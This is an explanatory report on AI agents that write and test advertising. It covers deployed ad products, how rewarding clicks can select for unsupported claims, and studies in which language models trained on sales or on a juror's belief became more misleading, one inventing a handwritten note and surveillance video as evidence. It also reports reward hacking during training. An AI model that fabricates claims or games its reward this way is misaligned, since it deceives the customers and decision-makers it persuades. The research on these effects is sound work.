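# Overseeing AI agents that write and test advertising for conversion

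## Advertising agents and how they are used today

An advertising agent is an AI system that writes, tests, places or delivers sales messages with little or no human approval of each message. The business supplies a goal, a budget and some limits, and the software decides the rest. Companies were pursuing this kind of automation before today's language models existed. Adgorithms, which was founded in 2010 and listed on a London stock market in 2015, marketed its product Albert as the first fully autonomous AI marketing platform. *Explaining AI marketing* (Rijo, 2026) separates three layers of technology that arrived about a decade apart and now run side by side: models that predict who will click and set a price, models that write text and make images, and agents that carry out a chain of steps across several platforms.

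### From brief to sale

A small firm that sells walking boots online for $120 might start an ad campaign with a brief, a short document that names the product, the likely buyers, the budget and the aim. A copywriter or a language model turns the brief into several variations, versions of one ad that differ in headline, picture or offer. One headline might read "Dry feet in any weather" and another "Walk further this winter".

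Advertising law has two main tools for checking such headlines. Substantiation is the duty to have adequate evidence for an objective claim before publishing it. An objective claim is one that evidence could show to be true or false. "Dry feet in any weather" is an objective claim, so the firm needs test results on file even if the boots never leak. Pre-clearance means that someone other than the writer, such as a colleague, a lawyer or an outside body, reviews and approves an ad before it runs. This method assumes that the text will not change after approval.

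The ad then goes to a platform such as Google or Meta. Each time someone opens a page with a free ad slot, the platform runs an auction, and software sets the firm's bid based on a prediction of how likely the viewer is to click or buy. Google's bidding tools use more than 20 signals for that prediction, including the device, location, time of day and search query. The winning ad then appears, which counts as one impression.

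Suppose each headline gets 10,000 impressions. "Dry feet" draws 200 clicks, a click-through rate (CTR) of 2 percent, and "Walk further" draws 150, or 1.5 percent. A conversion is the action the advertiser is paying to get, such as a booking, a sign-up or, in this case, a purchase. If 8 of the 200 people who clicked on "Dry feet" buy boots, the conversion rate is 4 percent. At $10 per thousand impressions (cost per mille, or CPM), the "Dry feet" headline costs $100, so each sale costs $12.50 in advertising, which is the cost per acquisition (CPA). Some platforms charge for each click instead (cost per click, or CPC).

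The comparison of the two headlines is an A/B test if the platform assigned viewers to them at random and kept the split fixed until the end. With 10,000 impressions each, the gap of half a percentage point is about 2.7 times its standard error (the typical size of a chance difference), so the firm can be fairly confident that "Dry feet" draws more clicks. The same gap with only 1,000 impressions each, 20 clicks against 15, could easily be due to chance.

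A fixed split also costs money, because half the audience sees the weaker ad until the test is over. In the example, the firm gave up about 50 clicks that way. Bandit allocation, named after the "one-armed bandit" slot machine, reduces the loss by shifting traffic to the leading version during the test. In Thompson sampling, a common method, the software keeps a range of click rates for each variation that fit the results so far. Before each impression, it draws one value at random from each range and shows the variation with the highest draw. New variations have wide ranges, so they get some exposure, but as evidence builds up, the weak ones are almost never shown.

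The important difference for a supervisor is that an A/B test ends, and a person can then look at the winner and decide whether to use it. A bandit has no such stopping point, so the winning headline may already have gone to most of the audience by the time someone looks. Both methods measure only what viewers did on a screen, so a supervisor could not tell from the results whether the boots leak.

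### Four degrees of autonomy

Products in use in late 2026 differ a great deal in who, if anyone, reads the words before the public does.

The least autonomous agents make suggestions, and a person chooses among them. Amazon Ads (2025) announced a chat tool in September 2025, now called Creative Agent, that researches the product and its audience, proposes ideas, lays them out as a storyboard and produces video and display ads. Amazon says advertisers can edit and give feedback at every stage, so they can read the script before the ad runs. Meta offers text suggestions in Ads Manager, its dashboard for setting up Facebook and Instagram ads. Those suggestions draw on how the advertiser's past ads performed, according to the trade site PPC Land, and Meta has trained one writing model, AdLlama, directly on click data. The advertiser still chooses the text, but earlier clicks influence the options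 offered.

A newer Meta tool shortens that cycle. It identifies which ads perform well, generates new ones from what worked and tests them, as Hutchinson reports in *Meta launches advanced AI ad features* (2026). Meta opened it to selected advertisers in June 2026 and describes it as a shared space for creative and media teams, which leaves room for a person to step in between rounds.

Google's text customization writes and tests ad text by itself. It takes snippets from the advertiser's web pages and adds sentences that a language model writes from those pages. Rijo explains that Google refreshes the texts at least every 48 hours and runs a machine-written version only when a model predicts that it will outperform the advertiser's copy. An advertiser who checks the account once a week may find that some wording has already run and been replaced.

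Meta's automatic enhancements can alter an ad after people have finished it. Bookshop.org, an online bookseller, discovered that one of its Meta ads carried an illustration its staff had not drawn. Meta had switched on a generative feature for the account through an update, as Rijo recounts in *Meta's AI rewrites the ads. From October 30, advertisers carry the risk* (2026). Exverus, a digital agency, said Meta's AI had translated copy, added links and generated images, sometimes on campaigns where nobody had switched the features on. So the public can see the new version before the advertiser does.

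Other agents run the whole campaign. They divide the budget, choose audiences, buy ad space and move money as results come in. Amazon Ads (2025) presented one such agent, Full-Funnel Campaigns, in November 2025 and made it central to its conference on September 29, 2026, according to Shields in *At its flagship unBoxed conference, Amazon Ads collapses buying silos* (2026). The advertiser provides a budget, a choice of products and approved "creative" (the finished ads). Amazon's software does everything else, across sponsored listings, display, video and streaming television, according to Brinsa in *Amazon Becomes Seller, Planner and Grader* (2026). For now, only advertisers in the United States can use it. Google's Performance Max works from much the same inputs.

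So an agent can control nearly all of the spending without writing any of the copy, which is one reason a single scale of "autonomy" can mislead. Meta is combining the two kinds of control. In October 2026 it announced that its business assistant would be able to generate creative elements, update targeting and change an ad's budget (Hutchinson, *Meta introduces new AI-powered tools at Ad Week 2026*, 2026).

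An agent that sells in conversation composes each message in reply to a customer, so nobody can approve the text in advance. Meta's Business Agent sells this way on WhatsApp and Messenger. According to Meta's *Conversations 2026* (2026), its tasks include recommending products from a catalog, booking appointments and closing sales. The business can set rules beforehand and decides when a member of staff steps in. The car rental company Movida reported that the agent resolved 85 percent of customer conversations without help from its team.

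ChatGPT shows ads during conversations, but the model does not deliver the sales pitch itself. *Generative AI Advertising as a Problem of Trustworthy Commercial Intervention* (Qiu and Mei, 2026) surveyed the official documentation of the main AI assistants as of May 2026. OpenAI's ads appeared below the answer with a clear label, and the company stated that they did not influence the answer. The automation is in the pricing, where OpenAI made automated bidding the default for new groups of ads in August 2026. Microsoft's Copilot goes slightly further and introduces each ad with a passage that explains its connection to the conversation. Anthropic has said that Claude will stay free of ads.

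The media professor Shelly Palmer compared seven companies that sell "agentic marketing" and found that they disagree on whether a person must sign off before an agent's work goes live. Klaviyo, which sells marketing software, includes the sign-off in its definition, while Amazon's guide leaves it out, as Rijo reports in *Shelly Palmer's 4 questions sort real AI agents from rebranded chatbots* (2026). Amazon's guide is inconsistent with its product, which still calls for approved creative. Palmer's essay is an opinion piece and tests no products, so how a tool handles new copy is better evidence of how it works.

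### Agents that buy from other agents

*AdTech 3.0*, published on November 13, 2026 by the UK's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), describes three phases of online advertising. Advertisers and publishers first made deals directly, then moved to "programmatic" trading, in which software buys and sells ad space automatically. The industry is now entering a third phase, built on language models and agents. Organizations are using or exploring these technologies to set campaign goals, choose and adjust audiences, coordinate work across advertising systems and place ads alongside chatbots.

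Advertisers may now state a goal in ordinary language and have an agent plan and adjust the campaign, but the ICO stresses that existing advertising systems still do the underlying work. The regulator found that agents create no new set of data protection requirements and that the organizations that use them remain accountable. Its remit is privacy law, which covers what the systems collect and infer about people, but not whether the ads are true.

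Buying agents also need a common language for dealing with the agents that sell ad space. One attempt to provide it is the Ad Context Protocol (AdCP), which a group of advertising technology companies including Scope3, Yahoo and PubMatic launched in October 2025. Digiday reported at the time that it began with two parts. One lets an agent turn a plain request, such as people in the UK who are planning a winter holiday and are ready to buy, into an audience. The other lets the agent buy space to reach that audience. As a safeguard, publishers must register their sales agents publicly, and buyers must check the publisher's web domain to confirm what an agent may sell, according to PPC Land.

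IAB Tech Lab, the industry's technical standards body, has a rival family of standards called the Agentic Advertising Management Protocols (AAMP). AAMP builds on the existing rules for automated auctions, while AdCP describes what a buying system must do but not how. A July 2026 version of AAMP added a field that records where a price came from, to stop buying agents from making up bid prices when they lacked real market data. Auctions finish in a fraction of a second, too fast for an agent that has to send messages across a network, so the Tech Lab's Agentic Real Time Framework (ARTF) lets the agent run on the host platform's own computers, as IAB UK's *Is the future agentic?* explains.

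Very little money passes through AdCP or AAMP so far, according to Jochen Schlosser, Adform's technology chief, in *Neither of ad tech's two AI agent protocols runs at scale* (Rijo, 2026). Adform sells software to both buyers and sellers of ads and pays engineers to support such standards, so Schlosser has a stake in them but also a good view of the traffic. In Schlosser's experience, advertisers "don't crave for autonomy they crave for assistance". Schlosser found that both protocols cover discovery, packaging, negotiation, targeting and the creation of opportunities to sell. These functions all concern where an ad runs, for whom and at what price, so an agent could follow either protocol perfectly and still buy space for a false claim.

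### Scale and claimed benefits

For now, most of the activity happens inside the large platforms. Amazon's advertising revenue has reached $78 billion a year, up from $2.95 billion in 2016 (Rijo, 2026, *Amazon's $78bn ad machine now sets the defaults agencies buy inside*). Meta reported in October 2026 that its advertising revenue had grown 26 percent in the latest quarter, more from higher prices than from more ads. These figures cover all advertising on the platforms, whether or not an agent was involved. They indicate how far a change in default settings can reach, but give little indication of how many ads agents wrote.

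More than one million businesses use Meta Business Agent every week, according to Meta's July 2026 report *Beyond chatbots*. But elsewhere in the report, Meta applies the same figure to "AI-enabled chatbots", and it describes chatbots that answer common questions, confirm opening hours and check stock as the foundation for agents that act. So the number of businesses whose agent closes sales could be much smaller.

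Companies advertise lower cost more than any other benefit. Amazon said in June 2026 that 65 percent of US advertisers saw better delivery with its Ads Agent's recommendations, with average reductions of 18 percent in CPM and 16 percent in CPA, according to AdNews' *Amazon Ads brings it's AI campaign agent to Australia* (2026). Meta credits its business assistant with a 12 percent lower cost per result, according to eMarketer's *Meta expands AI business assistant to all advertisers*. Both companies sell the ad space that their tools help advertisers buy. Advertisers who follow a tool's recommendations may also differ from those who ignore them, and these averages cannot separate the effect of that difference from the effect of the tool.

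Movida's result for conversational selling looks larger. Its conversion rate rose to 14.9 percent in the fourth week of a test with the agent, against its previous best of 9.7 percent. Prices, season and demand may all have been different when it achieved that earlier rate. Meta notes that the results are self-reported and "not identifiably repeatable".

The case for agents is stronger for small firms, because it depends mostly on price and labor. Amazon offers Ads Agent to self-service users in Australia at no additional cost (Mitchell, *Amazon launches Ads Agent for advertisers in Australia*, 2026), and Amazon Ads promises professional ads within hours. A three-person business could not hire a copywriter, a media buyer and overnight sales staff to do the same work. It is also unlikely to employ anyone to check the ads' claims, so the firms that gain the most from an agent may be the least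 able to supervise it.

Companies also promise more relevant ads. Hale (2026) reports in *Meta announces 'end-to-end' suite of AI advertising and marketing tools* that Meta aims to build an ad for each viewer, with the advertiser supplying only context and guidance. Qiu and Mei accept that people with little time and too much information can benefit from a system that finds suitable products and summarizes credible evidence. In their view, the hard part is telling this help apart from influence that benefits the seller and harms the buyer. An advertiser would see conversions rise in either case.

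## Choosing what to reward

An advertising agent improves by raising a score called its reward. Developers can train the model to write high-scoring text, or leave the model unchanged and use software to keep the variations that score best. In both cases, someone has to choose what to score, and they usually choose click-through rate (CTR) because clicks arrive quickly and in large numbers.

### How clicks become a training signal

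The best-documented example is AdLlama, a model that Meta trained on click data to suggest ad text. In *Improving Generative Ad Text on Facebook using Reinforcement Learning* (2025), Jiang, Nikulkov and colleagues, who all work or have worked at Meta, describe how they built and tested it.

The researchers started with old ads for which advertisers had entered several texts by hand. Within each ad, the picture, title and target audience stayed the same, so they attributed any difference in CTR to the text. Meta's software was also searching for the strongest text while the ads ran, so this was not quite the fixed random split of an A/B test. They kept English texts with at least 2,000 impressions and made about 7 million pairs, each labeled with the text that had the higher CTR.

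The next step was a reward model, a separate model that reads an ad text and returns a score. It rests on a standard formula, the Bradley-Terry model, in which the chance that text A beats text B depends only on d, A's score minus B's score:

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−d))

Two texts with equal scores each have a 50 percent chance of winning, and a text that leads by one point has a 73 percent chance. Training adjusts the scores until the texts that won are rated the likely winners. On pairs it had not seen before, the reward model picked the winner about 57 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for random guessing.

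The figure is low partly because the labels are unreliable. If two texts have true click rates of 3.0 and 3.3 percent and each gets 2,000 impressions, the weaker one will get more clicks nearly three times in ten. *CTR-Driven Ad Text Generation via Online Feedback Preference Optimization* (Chen, Ren and colleagues, 2025) describes the same problem on Alibaba's shopping sites. Models trained on pairs from products with few page views reached 52.3 percent accuracy, compared with 54.9 percent for products with moderate views and 57.6 percent for those with many. The team's first click-trained writing model beat the human-written text in only 42.1 percent of live comparisons. After the team gave more weight to large and repeatable differences, the system raised CTR by 1.11 percent over the human-written titles.

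In the last step, reinforcement learning, the language model writes a variation, the reward model scores it, and an algorithm makes high-scoring text more likely the next time. Averaged over many ads, Jiang and colleagues trained the model to maximize this quantity:

r(x, y) − β · KL(new model, reference model) − α · length(y)

Here x is the advertiser's original text, y is the new variation and r is the reward model's score. KL, the Kullback-Leibler divergence, measures how far the new model's probabilities for possible texts have moved from those of a reference model, normally the version from before this stage of training. The weight β sets how heavily this movement is penalized. The last term applies a penalty of α for each token (a word or piece of a word), because the model tended to write too much.

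No term in the formula depends on whether the ad is true. The KL penalty keeps the new model's outputs close to the old model's, so it protects honesty only to the extent that the old model was honest. The reward model was trained on human-written ads, so if exaggeration won those ads more clicks, the model could have learned to score it highly.

### What the AdLlama trial measured

From February 16 to April 25, 2024, Meta randomly assigned 34,849 US advertisers to a version of its text tool that ran either AdLlama or a model of the same size that had only learned to imitate good ads. Advertisers with AdLlama had a 6.7 percent higher CTR, about 3.3 percent compared with 3.1 percent. The standard error that Jiang and colleagues report gives a wide 95 percent interval for this increase, from under 1 percent to about 13 percent. Still, a reward model that was right only 57 percent of the time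 was enough to produce a measurable gain across thousands of businesses.

Jiang and colleagues write that the true goal is purchases per impression, but purchases are so rare that this figure is much noisier than click-through rate, so they "resort to CTR". The trial therefore leaves open whether the advertisers sold more.

The researchers also did not measure truthfulness, in the paper or its supplement. They measured clicks, impressions, ads and variations. The closest they came was a remark in the supplement that the machine-written examples in the imitation model's training data contained more invented details than the human-written ones. So the extra clicks could have come from clearer wording, bolder claims or both.

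The advertiser still chose the texts, up to five per ad. This is a light form of pre-clearance, though the trial has no data on how carefully advertisers read the texts. Those with AdLlama created 18.5 percent more variations, about 20 each compared with 17, so they had more to check. The training did not account for the advertiser's choice. Jiang and colleagues suggest that a later version could weight a text's CTR by how likely an advertiser is to choose it, which would teach the model what advertisers accept.

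### Goodhart's law in advertising

Goodhart's law holds that a measure becomes less reliable once people make it a target. AdLlama's developers saw this happen during training. After a certain number of steps, the reward score kept rising while the text became repetitive or irrelevant, because the language model was exploiting flaws in the reward model. This problem is known as over-optimization or reward hacking. To deal with it, the developers used a second reward model, trained on different data, and a small round of human comparisons to choose a saved version of the language model.

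The second reward model guards against text that scores well but would not draw clicks, but not against a false headline that people do click on. In that case the prediction is correct, but the click is a poor measure of what the customer got.

Ad-writing systems older than AdLlama provide some evidence of this. *Natural Language Generation for Advertising* (Murakami, Hoshino and Zhang, 2023), a survey of a decade of research, describes a 2021 system whose reward included a penalty for claims that its source text did not support. Without the penalty, the share of ads with such claims rose significantly. Typical examples were "free shipping" and "official site", phrases that attract clicks whether or not they apply. Of the 20 studies in the survey's overview table, eight addressed ad performance, and only two of those also addressed faithfulness to the source. A faithful ad can still be false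 if it repeats an error on the advertiser's own website.

### Selection alone causes drift

An agent can become less honest without any training. Suppose it writes 1,000 ads for the walking boots, and 50 of them (5 percent) make an unsupported claim, meaning an objective claim without adequate evidence on file. Those 50 have an average click-through rate (CTR) of 3.3 percent, compared with 3.0 percent for the other 950, because bold claims attract attention. Within each group, CTRs follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 0.3 percentage points. The software keeps the ten ads with the highest CTRs.

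An ad needs a CTR of roughly 3.74 percent to reach the top ten. That is about 2.5 standard deviations above the average for supported ads, and only 0.7 percent of them, between six and seven ads, reach it. It is about 1.5 standard deviations above the average for unsupported ads, and 7 percent of them, between three and four ads, reach it. About 35 percent of the winners therefore make an unsupported claim, up from 5 percent of the drafts.

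This happened without anyone asking for it and without any ad changing. It is an example of drift, a rise in misleading or manipulative content that optimization causes by itself. Stricter selection makes it worse. About 18 percent of the top 100 ads are unsupported, and the single best ad has about an even chance of being unsupported.

These figures assume that the software ranks ads by their true click rates. If it estimates those rates from 10,000 impressions per ad, chance changes the ranking slightly, and the share of the top ten ads that make unsupported claims falls to about 29 percent. Better measurement, which advertisers want, therefore speeds up the drift toward unsupported claims.

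Repeated selection makes unsupported claims spread much faster. Some tools, including one of Meta's, base new ads on earlier winners. If the next 1,000 drafts contain unsupported claims at the winners' rate of 35 percent, about nine of the next top ten will contain one. A reviewer who checked only the first batch of drafts would have found no problem with 95 percent of them.

A real agent may not copy its winners' claims so faithfully. Experiments such as *Moloch's Bargain*, a 2025 study with simulated audiences, can test whether language models drift like this when they compete for customers. The arithmetic also depends on unsupported claims having a 0.3-point advantage. If they drew no extra clicks, their share would stay at 5 percent however strongly the software selected for clicks.

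### Do misleading claims sell?

A misleading claim is one likely to give a reasonable consumer a false belief that matters to the decision. The revenue from such claims is hard to measure because companies seldom add or drop them at random. The best evidence comes from cases where a regulator forced companies to stop making them.

In *Demand for “Healthy” Products*, Rao and Wang (2015) studied four well-known US products whose makers had settled charges with the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency. Kellogg's had advertised that its Frosted Mini-Wheats cereal was "clinically shown to improve kids' attentiveness by nearly 20%". Dannon had promised that its Activia yogurt relieved irregularity and that its DanActive drink helped people avoid colds and flu. Ads for Airborne, a supplement, had promised "guaranteed" protection against colds.

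Rao and Wang used the purchase records of tens of thousands of households to compare sales before and after the orders. Monthly revenue fell by 12 to 67 percent, or $0.4 million to $3.8 million per product. Revenue from similar products that were unlikely substitutes, such as hot oatmeal for the cereal, did not fall in this way. Prices and total advertising hardly changed, so neither could explain much of the loss.

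Each order came with national press coverage, so shoppers may have left because the claim was gone or because they had just read that the company had misled them. Rao and Wang cannot separate the two. The cereal's market share had climbed while the claim was running, before any bad publicity and with no change to the recipe, which suggests that the claim itself affected sales. The sample is also narrow, because the study kept only four of the FTC's 135 cases over health claims, all involving established brands with enough sales data. Claims that failed to sell anything may never have reached the FTC.

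Rao and Wang's rough estimate is that the attentiveness claim brought Kellogg's about $105 million in extra revenue. The company later settled a class action for $4 million.

In *Do “Made in USA” Claims Matter?*, Kong and Rao avoided the publicity problem by running more than 900 eBay auctions over three months and varying only whether the listing carried the claim. The goods were cheap screen protectors for phones and watches that really were made in the United States. Listings with the claim sold for 28 percent more, according to INFORMS's *Do “Made in USA” Claims Make a Difference in Marketing Results?*. Bidders could not check where the item came from, so a dishonest seller could presumably have collected the same premium. The effect was smaller for brands that had to drop a false origin claim. Sales fell 2 percent for Gorilla Glue, 6 percent for Loctite glues and nearly 20 percent for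 Tramontina cookware, according to Chicago Booth's *The ‘Made-in-USA’ Label Boosts Prices, but Just a Little*.

The closest match to online clicks comes from "fake news" ads, which are sales pitches made to look like news articles. The FTC had such ads for acai cleanses and teeth whiteners taken down, while the sellers' own websites stayed open. Rao (2018), in *Deceptive Claims using Fake News Advertising*, found that interest in those sites then fell, though some people reached them through ordinary ads. Rao told Nguyen and Bhattacharjy (2022), in *Is Acai Your Next Miracle Weight Loss Berry?*, that the fake articles had brought in many more new visitors than regular ads. A system that counted clicks would have ranked the fake articles first.

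Ski resorts show how sellers respond to such incentives. Zinman and Zitzewitz (2016), in *Wintertime for Deceptive Advertising?*, compared the fresh snow that 437 North American resorts reported with government data for the same places, and found that the resorts reported 12 to 23 percent more. The resorts also reported about 22 percent more snow on weekend mornings than on weekdays, while the government figures barely differed. Skiers are freest on weekends to choose a resort based on its snow report.

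Most resorts were close to honest, but perhaps 10 to 15 percent added half an inch or more of snow to their weekend reports, and those few account for much of the effect. Zinman and Zitzewitz had no sales data, so they show that some sellers exaggerate when it seems likely to pay, but not that it does. In an earlier version (Zinman and Zitzewitz 2012), they even found signs in website visits that skiers discounted the weekend reports.

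Together, the studies support the selection example's premise for claims that buyers cannot easily check. The example gave unsupported claims a 10 percent advantage in clicks, which is small compared with most of the effects in these studies, though most of them measured sales or prices. The advantage also varies widely between products, so a firm cannot assume it knows how large it is for its own claims.

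### When honesty pays

A distinction that the economist Phillip Nelson drew in 1970 explains much of this variation. Buyers can judge a "search" quality, such as a boot's color, before they pay, but they discover an "experience" quality, such as whether the boot leaks, only by using it. Later economists added "credence" qualities, which buyers cannot judge even after using the product. For example, a parent who serves the cereal every morning cannot tell whether it made a child a fifth more attentive. In an economic analysis of deceptive advertising, Rubin concludes that deception is most likely, and does the most harm, when it involves credence qualities.

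For experience qualities, the main discipline is the customer's next purchase. Klein and Leffler (1981), in *The Role of Market Forces in Assuring Contractual Performance*, worked out when that is enough. In their model, a firm that cares only about money can sell poor goods at the price of good ones for one period, after which every customer knows and none returns. Honesty pays if the future profits it would lose are worth more today than the one-time gain. With an interest rate of r per period, the condition is:

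profit from one period of cheating < profit from one honest period × (1 + r) / r

At an interest rate of 5 percent, the last factor is 21. If customers buy new boots every year and an honest firm earns $10,000 a year from them, cheating is worthwhile only if it brings in more than $210,000 in a single year. If customers replace their boots only every ten years, the interest rate over each ten-year period is about 63 percent and the factor drops to 2.6. The deterrent also requires honest firms to earn extra profit that they could lose. When competition pushes the price of good boots down to their cost, honest firms earn no extra profit, and in the model every firm cheats.

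The model overstates how well the market deters cheating, because it assumes that news of cheating reaches everyone at once and that a cheat cannot start again under a new name. Klein and Leffler note that a steady supply of uninformed newcomers makes cheating more profitable. This fits Rao and Wang's data, in which the orders drove away mainly new customers from the four products, while loyal ones tended to keep buying. The point matters for online advertising because its use is largely to find new customers.

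Refunds make deceiving customers less profitable. Ski resorts that offered a money-back guarantee exaggerated their snowfall less at weekends than resorts that did not. It may also help if customers can check a claim before they act on it. Skiers had always been able to see the snow on arrival, but only after making the drive. In January 2009 a popular iPhone app made it easier for skiers to post their own reports from the slopes, and the exaggeration disappeared. Zinman and Zitzewitz call that result "merely suggestive" because other things changed around the same time.

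All of these forces act on the firm, but they affect an advertising agent only through its reward. A boot maker may have twenty years of repeat business to protect and still run an agent whose reward ends at the click. Losing a customer's future purchases doesn't reduce that agent's reward, so honest advertising can be best for the company and still earn the agent less than misleading advertising would.

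### Comparing the possible rewards

An advertiser can bring the agent's interests closer to its own by rewarding something that happens later than the click, but the feedback will be slower and noisier. The counts below are for the "Dry feet" headline, with the added assumption that buyers return one pair in eight.

| Reward | Events per 10,000 impressions | Delay | Deception it leaves unpunished |
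|---|---|---|---|
| Clicks | 200 clicks | Minutes to hours | Any claim that attracts a click, even one the product page contradicts |
| Purchases | 8 sales | Hours to weeks | Anything the buyer finds out after paying |
| Purchases net of returns and complaints | 8 sales, 1 return | Weeks, depending on the returns policy | Anything the buyer never notices or does not bother to report |
| Long-run customer value | At most 8 customers, who spend very different amounts | Months or years | Claims the buyer can never check; charges the buyer forgets to cancel |

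Noise makes tests expensive, especially when they count purchases instead of clicks. By the usual statistical standards, a firm needs about 1,600 events per variation to tell apart two variations that differ by 10 percent. Getting that many clicks takes some 80,000 impressions per variation, or $800 at $10 per thousand. Getting that many purchases takes about 2 million impressions per variation, or $20,000. A three-person business will rarely have that much traffic, so small advertisers have the strongest reason to fall back on clicks.

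Rewarding purchases removes one kind of deception. A headline that promises "90% off" attracts clicks, but most people leave when they see the full price on the next page, so their visits add nothing to a purchase-based reward. Some recent systems have moved in this direction. *RELATE* (2026), a framework for training ad writers, includes the conversion rate in its reward alongside quality and variety, and uses a method designed to handle sparse and delayed feedback. Other systems add separate scores for following rules. *Interactor* (2026), which writes descriptions for search ads, combines a predicted CTR with quality scores that a text earns only if it meets every rule on a list.

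Subtracting returns and complaints from sales makes the reward account for disappointed buyers. If the headline "Dry feet in any weather" sells more boots but half of them are returned because they leak, the headline loses its lead. However, the platform that runs the agent sees returns only if the firm reports them. The measure is also subject to Goodhart's law. An agent that also handles customer service could raise its score by making refunds harder to get, and its record would look the same as that of an agent with satisfied customers.

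Long-run customer value, the profit a firm expects from a customer over the whole relationship, is the reward closest to the future profits in Klein and Leffler's condition. But a firm can't wait years to choose a headline, so it predicts this value from a customer's first weeks. That prediction is another reward model whose errors an agent can exploit. Even a full record of a customer's purchases would miss some deception. Many loyal buyers of Frosted Mini-Wheats kept buying after the FTC exposed the false claim, so a parent won over by that claim could count as an excellent customer for years.

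None of the rewards in the table can catch false credence claims, because each reward depends on something the buyer notices. Only evidence gathered before the ad runs can catch them, and the duty of substantiation requires that evidence. For claims that buyers can test, a firm can combine a fast reward with a slow check. For instance, it can rank the boot headlines by clicks during the day and withdraw any winner whose return rate later rises above the average for the range, although this doesn't protect customers who buy before the headline is withdrawn.

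## Testing whether optimization makes an agent mislead

Selecting ads for clicks spreads unsupported claims only if those claims win clicks and the agent keeps writing them. To observe both, researchers can have a language model write sales messages, train it on the ones that sold best, give it new products to write about, and count the misleading messages before and after training.

### Training on what shoppers choose

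El and Zou (2025), in *Moloch's Bargain*, ran this experiment with two open models, Alibaba's Qwen3-8B and Meta's Llama-3.1-8B. Each has about 8 billion parameters, which is small by current standards. The models read descriptions of electronics from Amazon and wrote a one-paragraph pitch for each product. El and Zou instructed them to encourage customers to buy "while staying true to the provided description". They used 1,024 products for training and a different 1,024 for the final test.

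A third model, OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini, played 20 shoppers, each with a short biography. Each shopper compared two pitches, wrote down its thoughts and bought one of the two.

El and Zou tried two training methods. Rejection fine-tuning keeps only the pitch that most shoppers preferred and trains the model to make that text more likely. Text feedback does the same but also trains the model to predict the shoppers' thoughts, which may reveal what worked in the pitch.

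The researchers then compared each trained model's pitches head to head with those of its untrained version. If shoppers choose the trained model's pitch 56 percent of the time, its win rate is 6 points above an even split. To measure honesty, the researchers had GPT-4o read the description and the pitch and judge, using a question worded like US consumer law, whether the pitch promoted or excused unfair or deceptive practices.

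| Model and training method | Win rate above 50% | Flagged before training | Flagged after training | Relative rise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, rejection fine-tuning | 6.26 points | 2.28% | 2.41% | 5.7% |
| Llama, text feedback | 5.93 points | 2.28% | 2.60% | 14.0% |
| Qwen, rejection fine-tuning | 0.08 points | 0.91% | 1.43% | 57.1% |
| Qwen, text feedback | 0.52 points | 0.91% | 1.27% | 39.6% |

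El and Zou report in their abstract that a 6.3 percent increase in sales came with a 14.0 percent rise in deceptive marketing. They kept the abstract unchanged for the machine learning conference ICML in 2026. The first figure comes from Llama with rejection fine-tuning and the second from Llama with text feedback, so no single model produced both. The 6.3 percent figure is also a gain in win rate. Every simulated shopper had to buy one of two products, so a better pitch could take a sale from its rival but could not increase total sales.

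The 14 percent rise amounts to about three more flagged pitches in 1,024. El and Zou ran the judge three times and averaged the results. In two runs, it flagged 26 pitches both before and after training. In the third, it flagged 18 before and 28 after, so the whole increase comes from that run. Even with a perfectly consistent judge, the result would be inconclusive, because a gap of three pitches is only about half its standard error.

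Qwen's flagged pitches rose from about 9 to 13 or 15, depending on the method, but it sold hardly any better than before. These results don't fit the idea of a bargain in which a model gives up honesty for success.

El and Zou repeated the experiment with shoppers defined by age, sex, education and income instead of a biography. For Llama trained with text feedback, the number of flagged pitches rose from 25 to 37, and all three runs of the judge after training gave higher counts than any run before it. This is the strongest single result for sales, though the increase is only about 1.5 standard errors. Across both audiences, flagged pitches increased in all eight comparisons, and their average share rose from 1.7 to 2.1 percent. Eight increases out of eight would be unlikely if training had no effect, but the comparisons come in pairs that share a baseline, so they are weaker evidence than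 eight independent ones. Training probably made the pitches slightly more misleading, but the evidence is much weaker than the abstract suggests.

Optimization can also make a model mislead less. When El and Zou trained the models to win likes for social media posts about news articles, Llama's rate of disinformation fell from 7.78 to 5.53 percent. With the same method, Qwen's rate almost tripled, from 1.66 to 4.79 percent. An advertiser therefore cannot assume that a result for one model will hold for another.

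### Counting invented facts

El and Zou's judge had to decide what counts as deceptive, and it could only answer yes or no for a whole pitch. *Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization* (Wei, Desai and colleagues, 2026) uses a task in which individual fabrications are easier to spot. It draws on the records of 1,221 criminal trials at the Old Bailey, London's central criminal court, from 1674 to 1913. One model plays the prosecutor and receives a numbered list of evidence. A larger model plays the juror and, after each of three rounds, rates the likelihood that the defendant is guilty from 0 to 1.

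The researchers trained Qwen models with 4 billion and 8 billion parameters to play the prosecutor, using reinforcement learning. Apart from a small bonus for correct formatting, the reward was:

reward = juror's final belief − juror's initial belief

The prosecutor's instructions included "Be honest about what you present", but nothing in the reward depended on honesty.

The untrained models raised a skeptical juror's belief in guilt from 0.1 to 0.59 and 0.47. After 100 training steps, both raised it to 0.96. The number of invented claims rose from about one per game to more than six. In a case about a sailor's stolen bag, the trained model told the juror about a handwritten note that did not exist and a surveillance video from a pub.

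The trained 4-billion-parameter model invented evidence more often when it had trained against a tougher audience. It did so in 73 percent of games after training against a neutral juror and in nearly all games after training against the skeptical one. If the same holds for sales, an agent trained on reluctant customers may become more misleading than one trained on eager ones.

The habit also carried over to selling. Without further training, the models played a seller who wants a buyer to come and view a house. The seller knows which of five possible features, such as a garage or a quiet location, the house has. The trained models invented substantially more claims than the untrained ones, and the 8-billion-parameter model invented more than twice as many as it did before training. A developer who tests an agent only on the kind of task it trained on could therefore miss problems on other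 tasks.

To see which tactics worked, Wei and colleagues also had the models play 8,800 games under varied instructions. They measured how strongly each of 42 tactics correlated with the juror's final belief, controlling for differences between cases and set-ups. Inventing evidence, distorting it and telling the juror what to believe were among the most successful tactics. But some honest tactics, including plain logical argument, were also associated with larger shifts in belief. So honest persuasion could earn a high reward too, but the reward did not favor it over deception.

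The effect is far larger than in El and Zou's experiment. The training was more intensive, and the prosecutor had three long speeches to make things up in. The juror also had little reason to doubt the prosecutor, because its instructions said that any evidence the prosecutor revealed was true. Six inventions per game is therefore a poor guide to how often a real ad would mislead, but the increase from one to six is strong evidence that this kind of reward can make an agent drift toward making things up.

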